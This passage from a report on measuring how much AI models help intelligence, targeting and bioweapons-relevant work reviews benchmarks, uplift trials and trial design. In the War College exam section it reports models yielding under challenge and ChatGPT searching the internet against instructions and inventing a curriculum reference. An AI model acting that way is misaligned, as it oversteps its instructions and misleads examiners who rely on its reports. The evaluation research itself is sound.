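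The same paper describes a second system, which Haas and colleagues trained on Flickr and Wikipedia pictures, that provides a rough baseline Anthropic did not use. It had a median error of 383 km on one set of Flickr photographs and placed 10.4 percent of them within 1 km. Kimi K3 had almost the same median error on Anthropic's set, 385 km, and placed 16.7 percent within 1 km. These figures support only a loose comparison, because the two sets differ and more than half the locations in the older one were within 100 metres of a picture in the system's training data. Measured by median error, an open-weight model in 2026 did about as well as a specialised system from 2023, while the best closed model did far better than either.

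### Scoring, and the gap between closed and open models

The choice of score can make the gap between two models look large or small. For account linking, Anthropic used F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed links that are right) with recall (the share of true links that the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A tool with 90 percent precision and 68 percent recall has the same F1 score, 0.77, as one with 68 percent precision and 90 percent recall, but about a third of the second tool's links would wrongly connect two different people. An evaluator who cares about false accusations should report precision separately.

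On this measure, Mythos Preview came closest to the best score the data allowed. Kimi K3 did about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones. It was level with Mythos 5 and Opus 5 at sorting people into categories.

The two location tasks gave the following results.

| Model | Photographs: median error | Photographs within 1 km | Posts: median error |
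|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

On photographs, Kimi K3's median error is ten times that of Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview places only 1.4 times as many pictures within 1 km. The median can exaggerate differences between models when their guesses tend to be either close or very far off. Suppose one model places 51 of 100 photographs within 40 km and another places 49, and both miss all the others by at least 400 km. The first model's median error is at most 40 km and the second's is at least 400 km, though the first places only two more pictures within 40 km. This effect may explain part of the tenfold gap Anthropic reports, and the full distribution of errors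 would show whether it does.

When the models located people from their posts, the gap between open-weight and closed models nearly disappeared. The open-weight GLM 5.2 had a median error of 31.0 km, level with Sonnet 5, and every model did better than always guessing New York City, which gave a median error of 727 km. For a user who only needs to know which city someone lives in, the marginal uplift of the best closed model over Kimi K3 may be close to zero. None of the models offers much to a user who needs more precision. For 135 people, or 8 percent, at least one of the six models reliably guessed a location within 1 km of home. Anthropic judged that 95 of those people had given away their location directly, for instance by naming a hall of residence, and that the results for 23 were mostly lucky guesses.

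The drone tests produced a different ranking. Across nine settings of a simulated guidance task, software written by Opus 5 hit the target on 20 percent of 540 launches, compared with 13 percent for Mythos Preview, 10 percent for Mythos 5, 1.6 percent for Kimi K3 and 0.7 percent for Sonnet 5. On the easiest setting, Opus 5 reached 80 percent and Kimi K3 15 percent. In a second task, with a moving target, 53 percent of Kimi K3's flights came within the scoring distance, compared with 77 percent for the best Claude model. In a third task, on navigation, Kimi K3 did well under normal conditions but failed all four settings with interference, and no model succeeded on the hardest one. Anthropic calls these results "a floor rather than a ceiling" because the models worked without internet access or human help. The tests were also run in a simulator, and Anthropic says nothing substitutes for testing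 on hardware.

Opus 5 did best on these tests, but its error on photographs was nearly five times that of Mythos Preview, so the ranking of even one company's models changes from task to task.

Anthropic acknowledges that none of these figures is an estimate of uplift, and it has an interest in how people read them. It sells closed models, so evidence that Claude is ahead helps its sales. It also used the results to call for safety research on open-weight models and for continued protection of democracies' advantage in AI chips, and evidence that Chinese open-weight models are dangerous supports those calls. Not every result suits the company, since the near-tie on locating people from their posts suggests that refusing users access to Claude would achieve little on that task. But Anthropic chose the tasks, the prompts and the restrictions, so somebody else should rerun the tests before a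 government bases a rule on the size of the gap.

### Overhead imagery

Anthropic did not test models on satellite or drone imagery, which takes up much of analysts' time. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 models that read both images and text, using 10,738 overhead images of military scenes from 24 countries. Several of the researchers work at China's National University of Defense Technology. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 71.4 percent, and the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B averaged 69.6 percent. Models were good at naming the type of site, with a top score of 87.9 percent, and worse at counting objects, where no model exceeded 63.5 percent. They did even worse at drawing a box around a described object, where GPT-5.4 scored 49.9 percent and most open-weight models scored close to zero.

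There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers:

- Gemini 3 Flash scored exactly zero on drawing boxes despite having the best average. This may reflect a mismatch in how it writes coordinates more than an inability to find the object.
- GPT-5.4 drafted many of the questions and answers, and the descriptions for the boxes, before people corrected them. It was also one of the models under test, and may have had an advantage.
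- A small model, Phi-3 Vision, scored 96.8 percent on a category that includes judging whether a site is civilian, military or dual-use, while GPT-5.4 scored 30.3 percent. In a collection of military scenes, a model that nearly always answers "military" could do very well.
- All five closed models have an area-calculation score identical to their overall average, to two decimal places. That looks like a copying error, and a lead of 1.8 points is too small to trust on top of it.

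Lai and colleagues also report no human score, so readers cannot tell whether 71 percent is better or worse than a trained analyst would do.

Fine detail was also the main difficulty in other tests. *OmniEarth* (2026) found limits in fine-grained understanding, reasoning and robustness across 19 models and 28 tasks. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested a narrower kind of system, detectors that search for whatever object a user names. The best had an F1 of only 27.6 percent on aerial pictures with 80 possible categories. Cutting the list to about three categories per test improved performance fifteenfold. A benchmark with a short list of options can therefore make a system look far more capable than it would be for an analyst who doesn't know what is in the picture.

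The newest models do better on at least some work. In Zhang and colleagues' November test, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 85.4 percent of the answerable questions correctly on all three attempts. The six leading models scored 92.0 percent on questions whose answers they could compute from values in the data, but 61.1 percent on questions that required mapping a change from the images. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 54.0 percent overall, leaving a much larger gap than Lai and colleagues found. Neither test included the newer Kimi K3, so neither measures the current gap.

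Zhang and colleagues also altered the data from one satellite to simulate instrument drift, while leaving the others alone. This made 53.5 percent of the previously correct answers wrong. When they removed a few images at random instead, only 12 percent of answers changed. Every alteration was detectable by comparing satellites, yet the models identified the instrument as the cause in just 3.5 percent of the runs that went wrong. This is probably the most worrying result for military users, because adversaries have a strong incentive to feed misleading data to sensors, and a test that uses only unaltered data will not reveal the problem.

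### Military knowledge and the War College examination

Researchers have also begun to test what models know about war. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from military doctrine and defence news, and a model trained for the subject. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and found what they considered critical gaps. Such benchmarks can reveal that a model doesn't know the rules, but a high score is less informative, because an officer who can look up a rule gains little from a model that has memorised it.

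In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 the oral exam that senior officers at the college take after their core courses. Three panels, with eight examiners in all, questioned the models aloud in February and March 2026 and graded them on integrating course concepts, strategic thinking and communication. The examiners could follow up on any answer, which a written benchmark usually doesn't allow.

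All four models passed, with combined grades from B to A. On a scale where an A is 4.0, Claude averaged 3.98, ChatGPT and Grok 3.38, and Gemini 3.28. Six of the eight examiners rated the models overall as average or better compared with graduating students. Follow-up questions exposed faults that were not apparent in the first answers. All the models tended to give way when an examiner challenged them. ChatGPT searched the internet after being told not to and invented a reference to the college's curriculum.

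The models had no course materials. Gemini's speech also became garbled after 10 to 15 minutes on the voice interface, and its grades fell as the session went on. Boyce and colleagues therefore describe the passes as a lower bound on the models' ability. But the grades could also be too generous. Every examiner knew that the candidate was an AI, and no students sat the examination alongside the models for a blind comparison. ChatGPT's lowest grade in a single category was a B−, which would fail a student, who needs at least a B in all three. The statistical test that put Claude clearly ahead also treated several grades from each session as independent, so the lead is less certain than it appears.

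The examination is better evidence of what the model knows than of how much it would improve a staff's work. A US headquarters already has War College graduates, so a model that performs at their level may add little unless it is faster or always available. A small state without such officers might gain more, but only if the model's advice is reliable when no one on the staff is qualified to challenge it.

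CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* argues that defence has too few tests of any kind. CSIS searched a preprint server and found that benchmark studies of language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2 percent of these concerned defence, and most of those were about text-based cyberattacks or biosecurity. Such a search misses classified work, and CSIS was promoting its own benchmarking project. The paper also objects that most benchmarks use clean data and clear questions, while staff officers work with incomplete reports and an enemy who is trying to deceive them. CSIS wants the Pentagon to judge models as it would a junior staff officer, by whether they can interpret a commander's intent and cope with ambiguity, and to make uplift studies routine.

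## Learning from uplift trials in biology

Uplift studies are closer to routine in biology than in any other field. Researchers there have compared people with and without models for several years, first on written plans and then in a laboratory. None of these trials involved intelligence analysts, but they are still the best available guide to measuring uplift properly, and they show how even a careful trial can produce results that are hard to interpret.

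### From written plans to a laboratory

The early studies are now mainly of historical interest. Chan and colleagues trace the question of biological uplift to a classroom exercise at MIT in which students asked chatbots about pandemics, with no comparison group. RAND's 2024 study added a comparison group by randomly assigning 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts graded the plans, and the difference in viability was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023, and a study of 15 teams could have detected only a very large effect. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement, which was also not significant.

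Written plans also leave out the work people do with their hands. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, therefore put novices in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 153 participants, four fifths of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

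All participants received four hours of training in using language models, then had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that stood in for parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. Those who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used a model. The researchers had registered completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome in advance.

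Four people in the model group did so (5.2 percent), and five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

Two more finishers in the group with models would have put that group ahead. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting the rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The absolute difference is more informative, because a standard calculation from the same counts puts the largest plausible gain at about 7 percentage points. In a companion study, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them. The trial makes that 15-point gain very unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

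The intermediate results look better for the models. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the model group than in the internet group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Using a statistical analysis that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more a reason to run another trial than a reliable finding.

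Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them increasingly believed they were missing out.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result. Researchers from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities gave 57 novices biology problems to solve entirely on a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47, who could program, typically each did one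 longer task, either with models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or about three and a half times. The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, is actually an odds ratio, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The effect is large by either measure, and it appeared on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The assisted novices beat human experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

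They often did worse than the models alone, however. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49 percent by itself and novices with models scored 25 percent. Some people evidently overruled good answers or never managed to get them. Overconfidence was common too: when participants with models said they were 100 percent sure, they were right about 45 percent of the time. (Participants without models were right about 35 percent of the time.)

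The exception among the eight was a long virology task, on which the internet group scored 58 percent and the model group 53 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for this task, and they suspect that this removed the main help a model would have given, which was finding the right source and extracting what mattered. The result is shaky, because participants did not see a required section of the instructions and some models refused to help. But if the explanation is right, much of the uplift on desk tasks comes from search, and a user who already has the right document will gain less.

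### How both results can hold

The two studies used models of roughly the same generation, so progress in AI between them can't explain the difference. The obvious explanation is physical skill. A model can describe a lab procedure, but the novice has to carry it out, notice when it goes wrong and work out why. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found a similar split among professional scientists, who use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

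Low completion rates also make even a large uplift hard to detect. Suppose a project has a desk stage and a bench stage. A model raises success at the desk stage from 20 to 60 percent, but only 10 percent of those who reach the bench stage complete it, with or without a model. Overall completion triples, from 2 to 6 percent. In a trial with 75 people in each group, one or two would be expected to finish without the model and four or five with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks.

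In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND offered a third explanation after reviewing the transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined a step that participants did on a computer, choosing the right materials and method before any bench work. Of the 60 people with models who reached this step, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many had asked for several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. On the new count, only 29 used a combination that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41 percent of those 29, compared with 21 percent of the original 56.

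Much of the failure that people had blamed on poor manual skill therefore happened at the computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They interpret the 41 percent cautiously, since the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway, and 17 of the 29 did fail there. A claim about uplift also needs the same recount for the internet group, whose members had asked for the right materials about as often.

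SecureBio staff go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). Drawing on some 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, so security shouldn't rely on inexperience. They may be right, but this is experienced people's judgement of what beginners can manage, and experts' forecasts of that kind for the Active Site trial were far off. SecureBio also contributed to the computer study and the reanalysis, so fewer independent groups support this side of the debate than the number of publications suggests.

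### Amazon's test for material uplift

In the largest of the recent studies, Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tested an unreleased model in all four CBRN domains. They went back to using written plans and tried to decide beforehand what would count as a worrying result. They invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams or participants (the paper uses both words, and the group sizes it lists add up to 531). Each wrote a plan for a fixed scenario under one of three conditions.

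| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Plans with a search engine only | Revises the same plan with the model |
| Control only | Plans with a search engine only | Does not take part |
| Treatment only | Plans with the model | Does not take part |

The uplift in creating a plan is the treatment-only group's average grade minus the average first-day grade of the other two groups combined. The uplift in revising a plan is the crossover group's second-day grade minus its first-day grade. Four to six specialists graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Some judged the science, and others judged whether the operation would work.

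Amazon called an uplift "material" only if the same measure improved in both comparisons. Each improvement had to be statistically significant after correcting for testing many measures, and equal to at least a tenth of the scale. Only the radiological domain met these criteria. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of revised plans but not the science. In at least one domain, the two kinds of uplift moved in opposite directions, which a study of only one kind would not have shown.

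Expert-level instruction was a poor predictor of uplift. Specialists rated the model's instruction expert-level or better in 69 percent of the chemical cases and 68 percent of the radiological ones, so grading its output alone would not have distinguished the two fields.

The design has no group that revises plans on the second day without the model, and anyone copying it should add one. People often improve a draft after a night's sleep, so some of the apparent uplift in revising may come from the extra day. The extra day can't cause a false alarm by itself, because the rule also requires an improvement in plans written from scratch, but it makes the revision figures hard to interpret. Requiring both improvements could also miss a real danger, since a model that helped only with new plans would not trigger an alarm.

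Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the graders' estimates of success are informed guesses. Amazon was also testing its own product, though it did report an unwelcome result. It then changed the model's training and content filters and ran the test again, and the model no longer exceeded the limits. The discussion of release thresholds covers how developers choose such limits.

Amazon, Active Site and the Scale AI study all compared models with the internet, so they measured total uplift and not marginal uplift.

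### Evidence from the rest of 2026

No new laboratory trial on the scale of Active Site's seems to have appeared in the second half of 2026, although the models in that trial are now far from the frontier. The most relevant addition is Anthropic's April safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, which includes two trials of biological planning by people with training. PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 on average with models, against 0.37 with the internet only, though none of the plans was fully viable. Only 33 people took part, and Anthropic was assessing its own model, but the gain suggests that models can help trained people as well as novices on desk tasks.

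Developers meanwhile rely on small panels of experts and on tests without users. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. An independent assessment by MCNAIR found that this conclusion depended mostly on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with three giving feedback on chemical weapons. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's newest biology tests. In one capability evaluation, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, and in another it runs a laboratory workflow in simulation.

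Part of the reason is that these trials are slow. A senior author on the Active Site trial, writing for the evaluation nonprofit METR, says that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial took a team of four more than a year, while a developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Cost was less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million and one leading biology benchmark cost an estimated $2.9 million. The proposed remedy is to run large trials about twice a year, on several models at once, and use them to check whether the quick tests still predict anything. This works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which rules out models whose weights are already public.

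### How targeting differs

| | Biology | Intelligence and targeting | What changes for measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | A rare catastrophe, which one success could cause | A continuous advantage, built from many small gains | Biology has to estimate the chance of a rare success. For targeting, the average gain per day matters more |
| User of most concern | A novice acting alone or in a small group | Usually a professional with colleagues, records and software, though individuals matter too | A novice trial says little about a trained staff, and the baseline is much higher |
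| Main work | Laboratory skill, after planning at a desk | Mostly desk work, which depends on sensors and weapons that others operate | Evaluators can test most of the work on a computer |
| Demand | Illegitimate for weapons, legitimate for medicine and research | Partly lawful, since states may defend themselves | The same uplift is a benefit in one user's hands and a harm in another's |
| Realism | Harmless stand-ins, or plans that nobody may carry out | Past cases with known answers, which lawful staff can work through again | Military trials can come closer to the real task |

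The difference in the first row has the largest consequences. In biology, a model that raised the completion rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would cause widespread alarm, but no affordable trial could detect the change. Targeting staffs often succeed at similar tasks they do every day, so each participant can contribute dozens of results, which makes statistical noise easier to manage. But the effects that matter are also smaller. Even a 5 percent gain is worth having across hundreds of teams, and a trial that can only detect a doubling would miss it.

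The difference in demand affects how people use the results. A better radiological attack plan has no benefits to weigh, so Amazon could treat any material uplift as a fault to remove. An army testing a model on its own analysts hopes for a large uplift and may be tempted to design the trial to produce one. A developer worried about hostile users hopes the uplift is small.

### What carries over

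Both novice studies confirm that a model's own score is a poor guide to what a person will achieve with it. In the laboratory study, the score overstated how well novices would do. In the computer study, assisted novices scored well below the model on several sets of questions and above it on one.

Active Site's practice of recording intermediate steps is worth copying. If the researchers had recorded only who finished, they would have had nine successes to analyse and could have concluded very little. In intelligence work, an evaluator can record whether the analyst found the relevant report, matched it to the right object and reached the right judgement, as well as recording the final product. A gain at one step does not guarantee a better final result. In the laboratory, people with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but were right no more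 often, and an intelligence cell could easily show the same pattern.

A year later, the trial's full transcripts and notebooks made it possible to correct the most common reading of its results. Without them, the argument about poor manual skill would never have been settled. Records of classified work are harder to share, but an army can at least keep them for its own reviewers.

Evaluators should also collect forecasts before a trial, both to test informed people's impressions and to help interpret the results. The Active Site forecasts show how far off informed people can be, and claims about Maven rest largely on such people's impressions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would go with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused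 outbreak. They may be wrong, but they did not expect harm to increase by the same factor as performance on a task, and there is no reason to expect that in war either.

Amazon's rule that an effect must be both statistically significant and large enough to matter also suits military staff work. Evaluators should base the minimum size on the decision at hand, because a difference of a tenth of a grading scale has no particular meaning for a targeting cell.

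### Does the physical bottleneck matter less?

Models should arguably help intelligence staff more than they helped the laboratory novices, because intelligence work is mostly desk work. When the product is a written judgement, staff don't need trained manual skills to turn the model's answer into finished work. If this is right, the computer study is the better guide to military uplift, and the disappointing laboratory result is no reason to expect little uplift in targeting. Anthropic's trial with PhD-level biologists supports this argument, as it suggests that models can greatly improve trained people's performance on desk tasks.

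The argument is probably right about the direction of the effect, but the effect could be far smaller than the computer study suggests. Choosing the materials and method was desk work, yet 31 of the 60 laboratory participants with models who reached that step got it wrong. The models of 2026 are better, but an analyst's question about an ambiguous vehicle in a poor image may be as hard for them as that choice was for the models of 2025. An enemy would also plant false evidence, which nobody did in the biology questions.

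Professionals also start from a much higher baseline. The novices in the computer study had about 5 percent accuracy without models, which left room for a threefold rise. A cell that already gets 80 percent of its leads right can improve its accuracy by a quarter at most, so any larger gain has to come from speed, volume or cost. The gain may shrink further for staffs whose software already gives them the right documents, as the virology task with the key paper suggests.

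Even with a model's help, people still have to fly the drone that films the truck and act on what the analysts conclude. A state already has people and equipment for this, so more desk work may be what it lacks. A small armed group may have neither, and a model that writes excellent assessments will not supply them. The laboratory result is a reasonable warning for that group, but a much weaker one for a security service that wants to identify the people behind a set of anonymous accounts, because most of that job is desk work and the police can do the rest.

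## Running controlled trials with analysts

Several controlled trials in biology have compared people working with a model to people working without one. Almost no such trials of intelligence work are public, and none appears to have randomly assigned serving analysts to do their normal work with or without a language model. An agency that wants an uplift figure will probably have to run its own trial. The method is standard, but qualified people are scarce, much of the data is secret, and AI is spreading into the software that a control group would use.

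### Recruiting analysts and choosing cases

Some specialities have only a handful of qualified people, and a trial takes them away from their work. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of how much language models help their users, most often in biology. The median trial had 110 participants, probably more than most specialised intelligence units could spare. One interviewee had recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much, and an intelligence trial may likewise have to use students or retired analysts.

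People who aren't analysts can sometimes stand in for them in a trial. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) asked 32 US government analysts to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Before any training, the analysts were right 72 percent of the time. Members of the public scored about 75 percent in an earlier study, which used the larger pool that these images came from. A trial of that task could therefore have recruited members of the public instead of analysts. The same is unlikely to hold for weighing conflicting reports, but an evaluator can check by giving a few analysts and a few stand-ins the same cases without AI.

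As in a test of the model alone, the answers must not be in the model's training data, so evaluators can use closed files only if the outcomes stayed secret or became public after the training cutoff. Forecasting avoids this problem because the events haven't happened yet, but evaluators have to wait for the answers. If the files are classified, the graders and the statistician also need clearance, and the model has to run on a classified network, where the newest version may not be available. One compromise is to run a large trial on unclassified cases and a small one on classified files, then check whether the results roughly agree.

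At least some of the cases should require analysts to form hypotheses, judge between competing interpretations, assess confidence and surface dissent. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, describes these tasks as the core of analysts' work. Look-up questions are easy to mark, but they don't test these skills.

A small pilot can show whether the cases are too easy. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI mostly completed the protocol, which left little room for a model to improve their results.

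### Fixing the tools and training people

Both groups should have the same computers, records and screen layout, with the AI panel switched off for the control group. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of a better search box for the effect of the model. The model's version and settings should also stay fixed. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a public model had begun refusing more requests while the team was still designing its experiment. A closed network helps because nobody can update the model without the operator's knowledge.

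Control groups sometimes use AI against the rules, which makes the measured effect too small. If the model raises accuracy by 20 points and a fifth of the control group secretly uses it, the measured gain is 16 points. The interviewees suggested restricting laptops, monitoring participants, and letting them admit to cheating after the study without penalty. Running the trial in a secure room without phones prevents most of this cheating.

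Comparing analysts with and without AI becomes less informative once AI is built into ordinary work software. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Once that happens, a group without AI will no longer represent normal work at the agency, and most trials will compare one model with another. An agency that wants to know its total uplift from AI should measure it before the tools are in use everywhere. If it has to introduce them in stages, it can randomly choose which units get them first and compare those with the units still waiting.

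How much practice analysts need before a trial depends on what the trial is meant to measure. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete novices would show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. A trial in the first week would therefore measure something different from a trial six months later, and a commander may want both results.

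Training can also make people less accurate. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes an experiment in which consultants worked on a business case that GPT-4 handled badly. Those without AI were right 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.6 percent for those with GPT-4 and 60 percent for those who also got an overview of how to prompt it. GPT-4 is long out of date, but people can still become fluent with a tool without learning when to distrust it. Evaluators should include some cases that the model gets wrong, in about the proportion that analysts would meet at work. The control group should practise with its own tools for as long as the AI group practises with the model.

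### Assigning people and grading their work

With 30 participants, random assignment can easily put most of the veterans in one group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends measuring expertise and skill with AI beforehand, grouping similar people into blocks, and randomising within each block. If analysts sit together and share what they find, the evaluator has to randomise whole teams instead of individuals. This reduces the effective sample size, because ten teams of eight then count as closer to 10 participants than 80.

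Analysts will know whether they have the model, so only the graders can be blind. An assistant should strip out formatting and file metadata, shuffle the products and give each to at least two graders. The guidelines suggest requiring a score of at least 0.70 on a standard measure of agreement between graders, where 1 is perfect. Graders can still sometimes recognize model-written prose, so it helps to ask them to guess which analysts had the model. If they guess well, the evaluator should rely more on questions with a fixed answer key.

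### Analysing as planned and reporting nulls

Before the trial starts, the evaluator should file a dated plan that specifies one main outcome and how to treat dropouts and missing answers. The AEA RCT Registry, a public register that economists use, shows old and new versions of a plan side by side so that readers can see what changed. If the trial is classified, the evaluator can file the plan with an inspector outside the unit.

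The main analysis should keep all analysts in the group they were assigned to, including those who had the model and ignored it. Real staffs include such people, and dropping them would leave only those who chose to use the model, who may be better analysts to begin with. Researchers can also report a separate estimate for analysts who used the model.

Suppose 95 analysts with the model get 52 percent of their cases right and 95 without it get 48 percent. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 18. If a gain of 10 points would justify buying the tool, this trial cannot rule it out. The evaluator should decide in advance on the smallest gain that matters, and report "no useful uplift" only if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes that gain, the result is inconclusive.

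Agencies also need to publish null results. Of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were not expected to be published, for security or commercial reasons. An agency can often release the number of participants, the estimated effect and its uncertainty interval while keeping the cases secret.

### How many analysts a trial needs

Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists, and 80 percent is a common target. Suppose analysts judge 48 percent of cases correctly without the model, and the agency wants to detect a rise to 68 percent. If each analyst judges one case, the number needed in each group is:

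$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

- $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, 0.48 and 0.68, and $\bar{p}$ is their average, 0.58.
- $z_{\alpha}$ is 1.96, which allows a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when the model makes no difference.
- $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84, which gives 80 percent power.

The numerator is about 3.78 and the denominator is 0.04, so $n$ is about 95 per group, or 190 analysts in all. The registered plan for a trial of AI help with company mergers has groups of similar size, with 300 managers in three groups and 81 percent power to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, close to the effect in this example.

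Smaller effects take many more analysts to detect. A rise from 48 to 58 percent needs about 390 per group. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a false-alarm risk of 0.5 percent for new claims about AI, which raises the original 95 analysts per group to about 161. That threshold is reasonable for a finding that other people will build on, but an agency choosing between two tools may prefer to accept a higher risk of a false alarm and get an answer with fewer analysts.

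Asking each analyst for more than one judgement saves a lot of people. Judgements by the same person are partly repetitive, though, because a strong analyst tends to do well on everything. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between people. If each analyst judges $m$ cases, each group needs

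$$\frac{n\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{m}$$

analysts. With 20 cases each and $\rho = 0.1$, that is 14 per group. More cases help less and less, and even an unlimited number would leave about ten people in each group.

### Crossing over, and what can go wrong

In a crossover, every analyst works with the model on some cases and without it on others, and half start with the model. Each analyst is compared with themselves, so differences in general skill cancel out. With $m$ cases under each condition, the whole trial needs about $n(1-\rho)/m$ analysts.

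| Design | Cases per analyst | Analysts in total |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 1 | 190 |
| Two groups | 20 | 28 |
| Crossover | 10 with the model, 10 without | 9 |

The estimate of nine analysts is optimistic because it assumes that everybody gains equally from the model. If the gain varies between analysts with a standard deviation of 15 points, the trial needs 13, and very small trials need two or three more because they estimate that variation poorly. Results from so few people are also weak evidence about how other analysts would perform. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people reproduced the results of 20 scientific papers, sometimes with an AI agent and sometimes by hand. The trial detected a benefit but was too small to show whether the agent helped in some fields and not in others. The five participants were also co-authors of the study and knew what it was testing.

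The main risk of a crossover trial is that analysts carry what they learn in one round into the next. Suppose the model raises accuracy from 48 to 68 percent, but analysts who start with it learn a way of checking sources that raises their later unaided accuracy to 56 percent. Those who start unaided show a gain of 20 points and those who start with the model show 12, so the trial's average estimate is 16 points instead of 20. A break between rounds may help analysts forget particular cases, but they will keep a useful habit.

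Comparing only the first rounds avoids this error but discards half the data. Alternatively, everyone can start unaided, and the evaluator can then give the model to a random half while the rest continue without it. This adds the comparison group that Amazon's study lacked, and the unaided round still lets the evaluator adjust for differences in skill. This design is probably better if analysts are likely to learn a lot from the model.

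The cases have to change between rounds, and one set may be easier than the other. The trial by Kamali and colleagues shows how this can distort a result. They were testing a 30-minute lesson on spotting AI-generated images, not help from AI. Each analyst judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 after it. They assigned one group at random to see set A first and the other to see set B first. Their published regression implies these accuracies:

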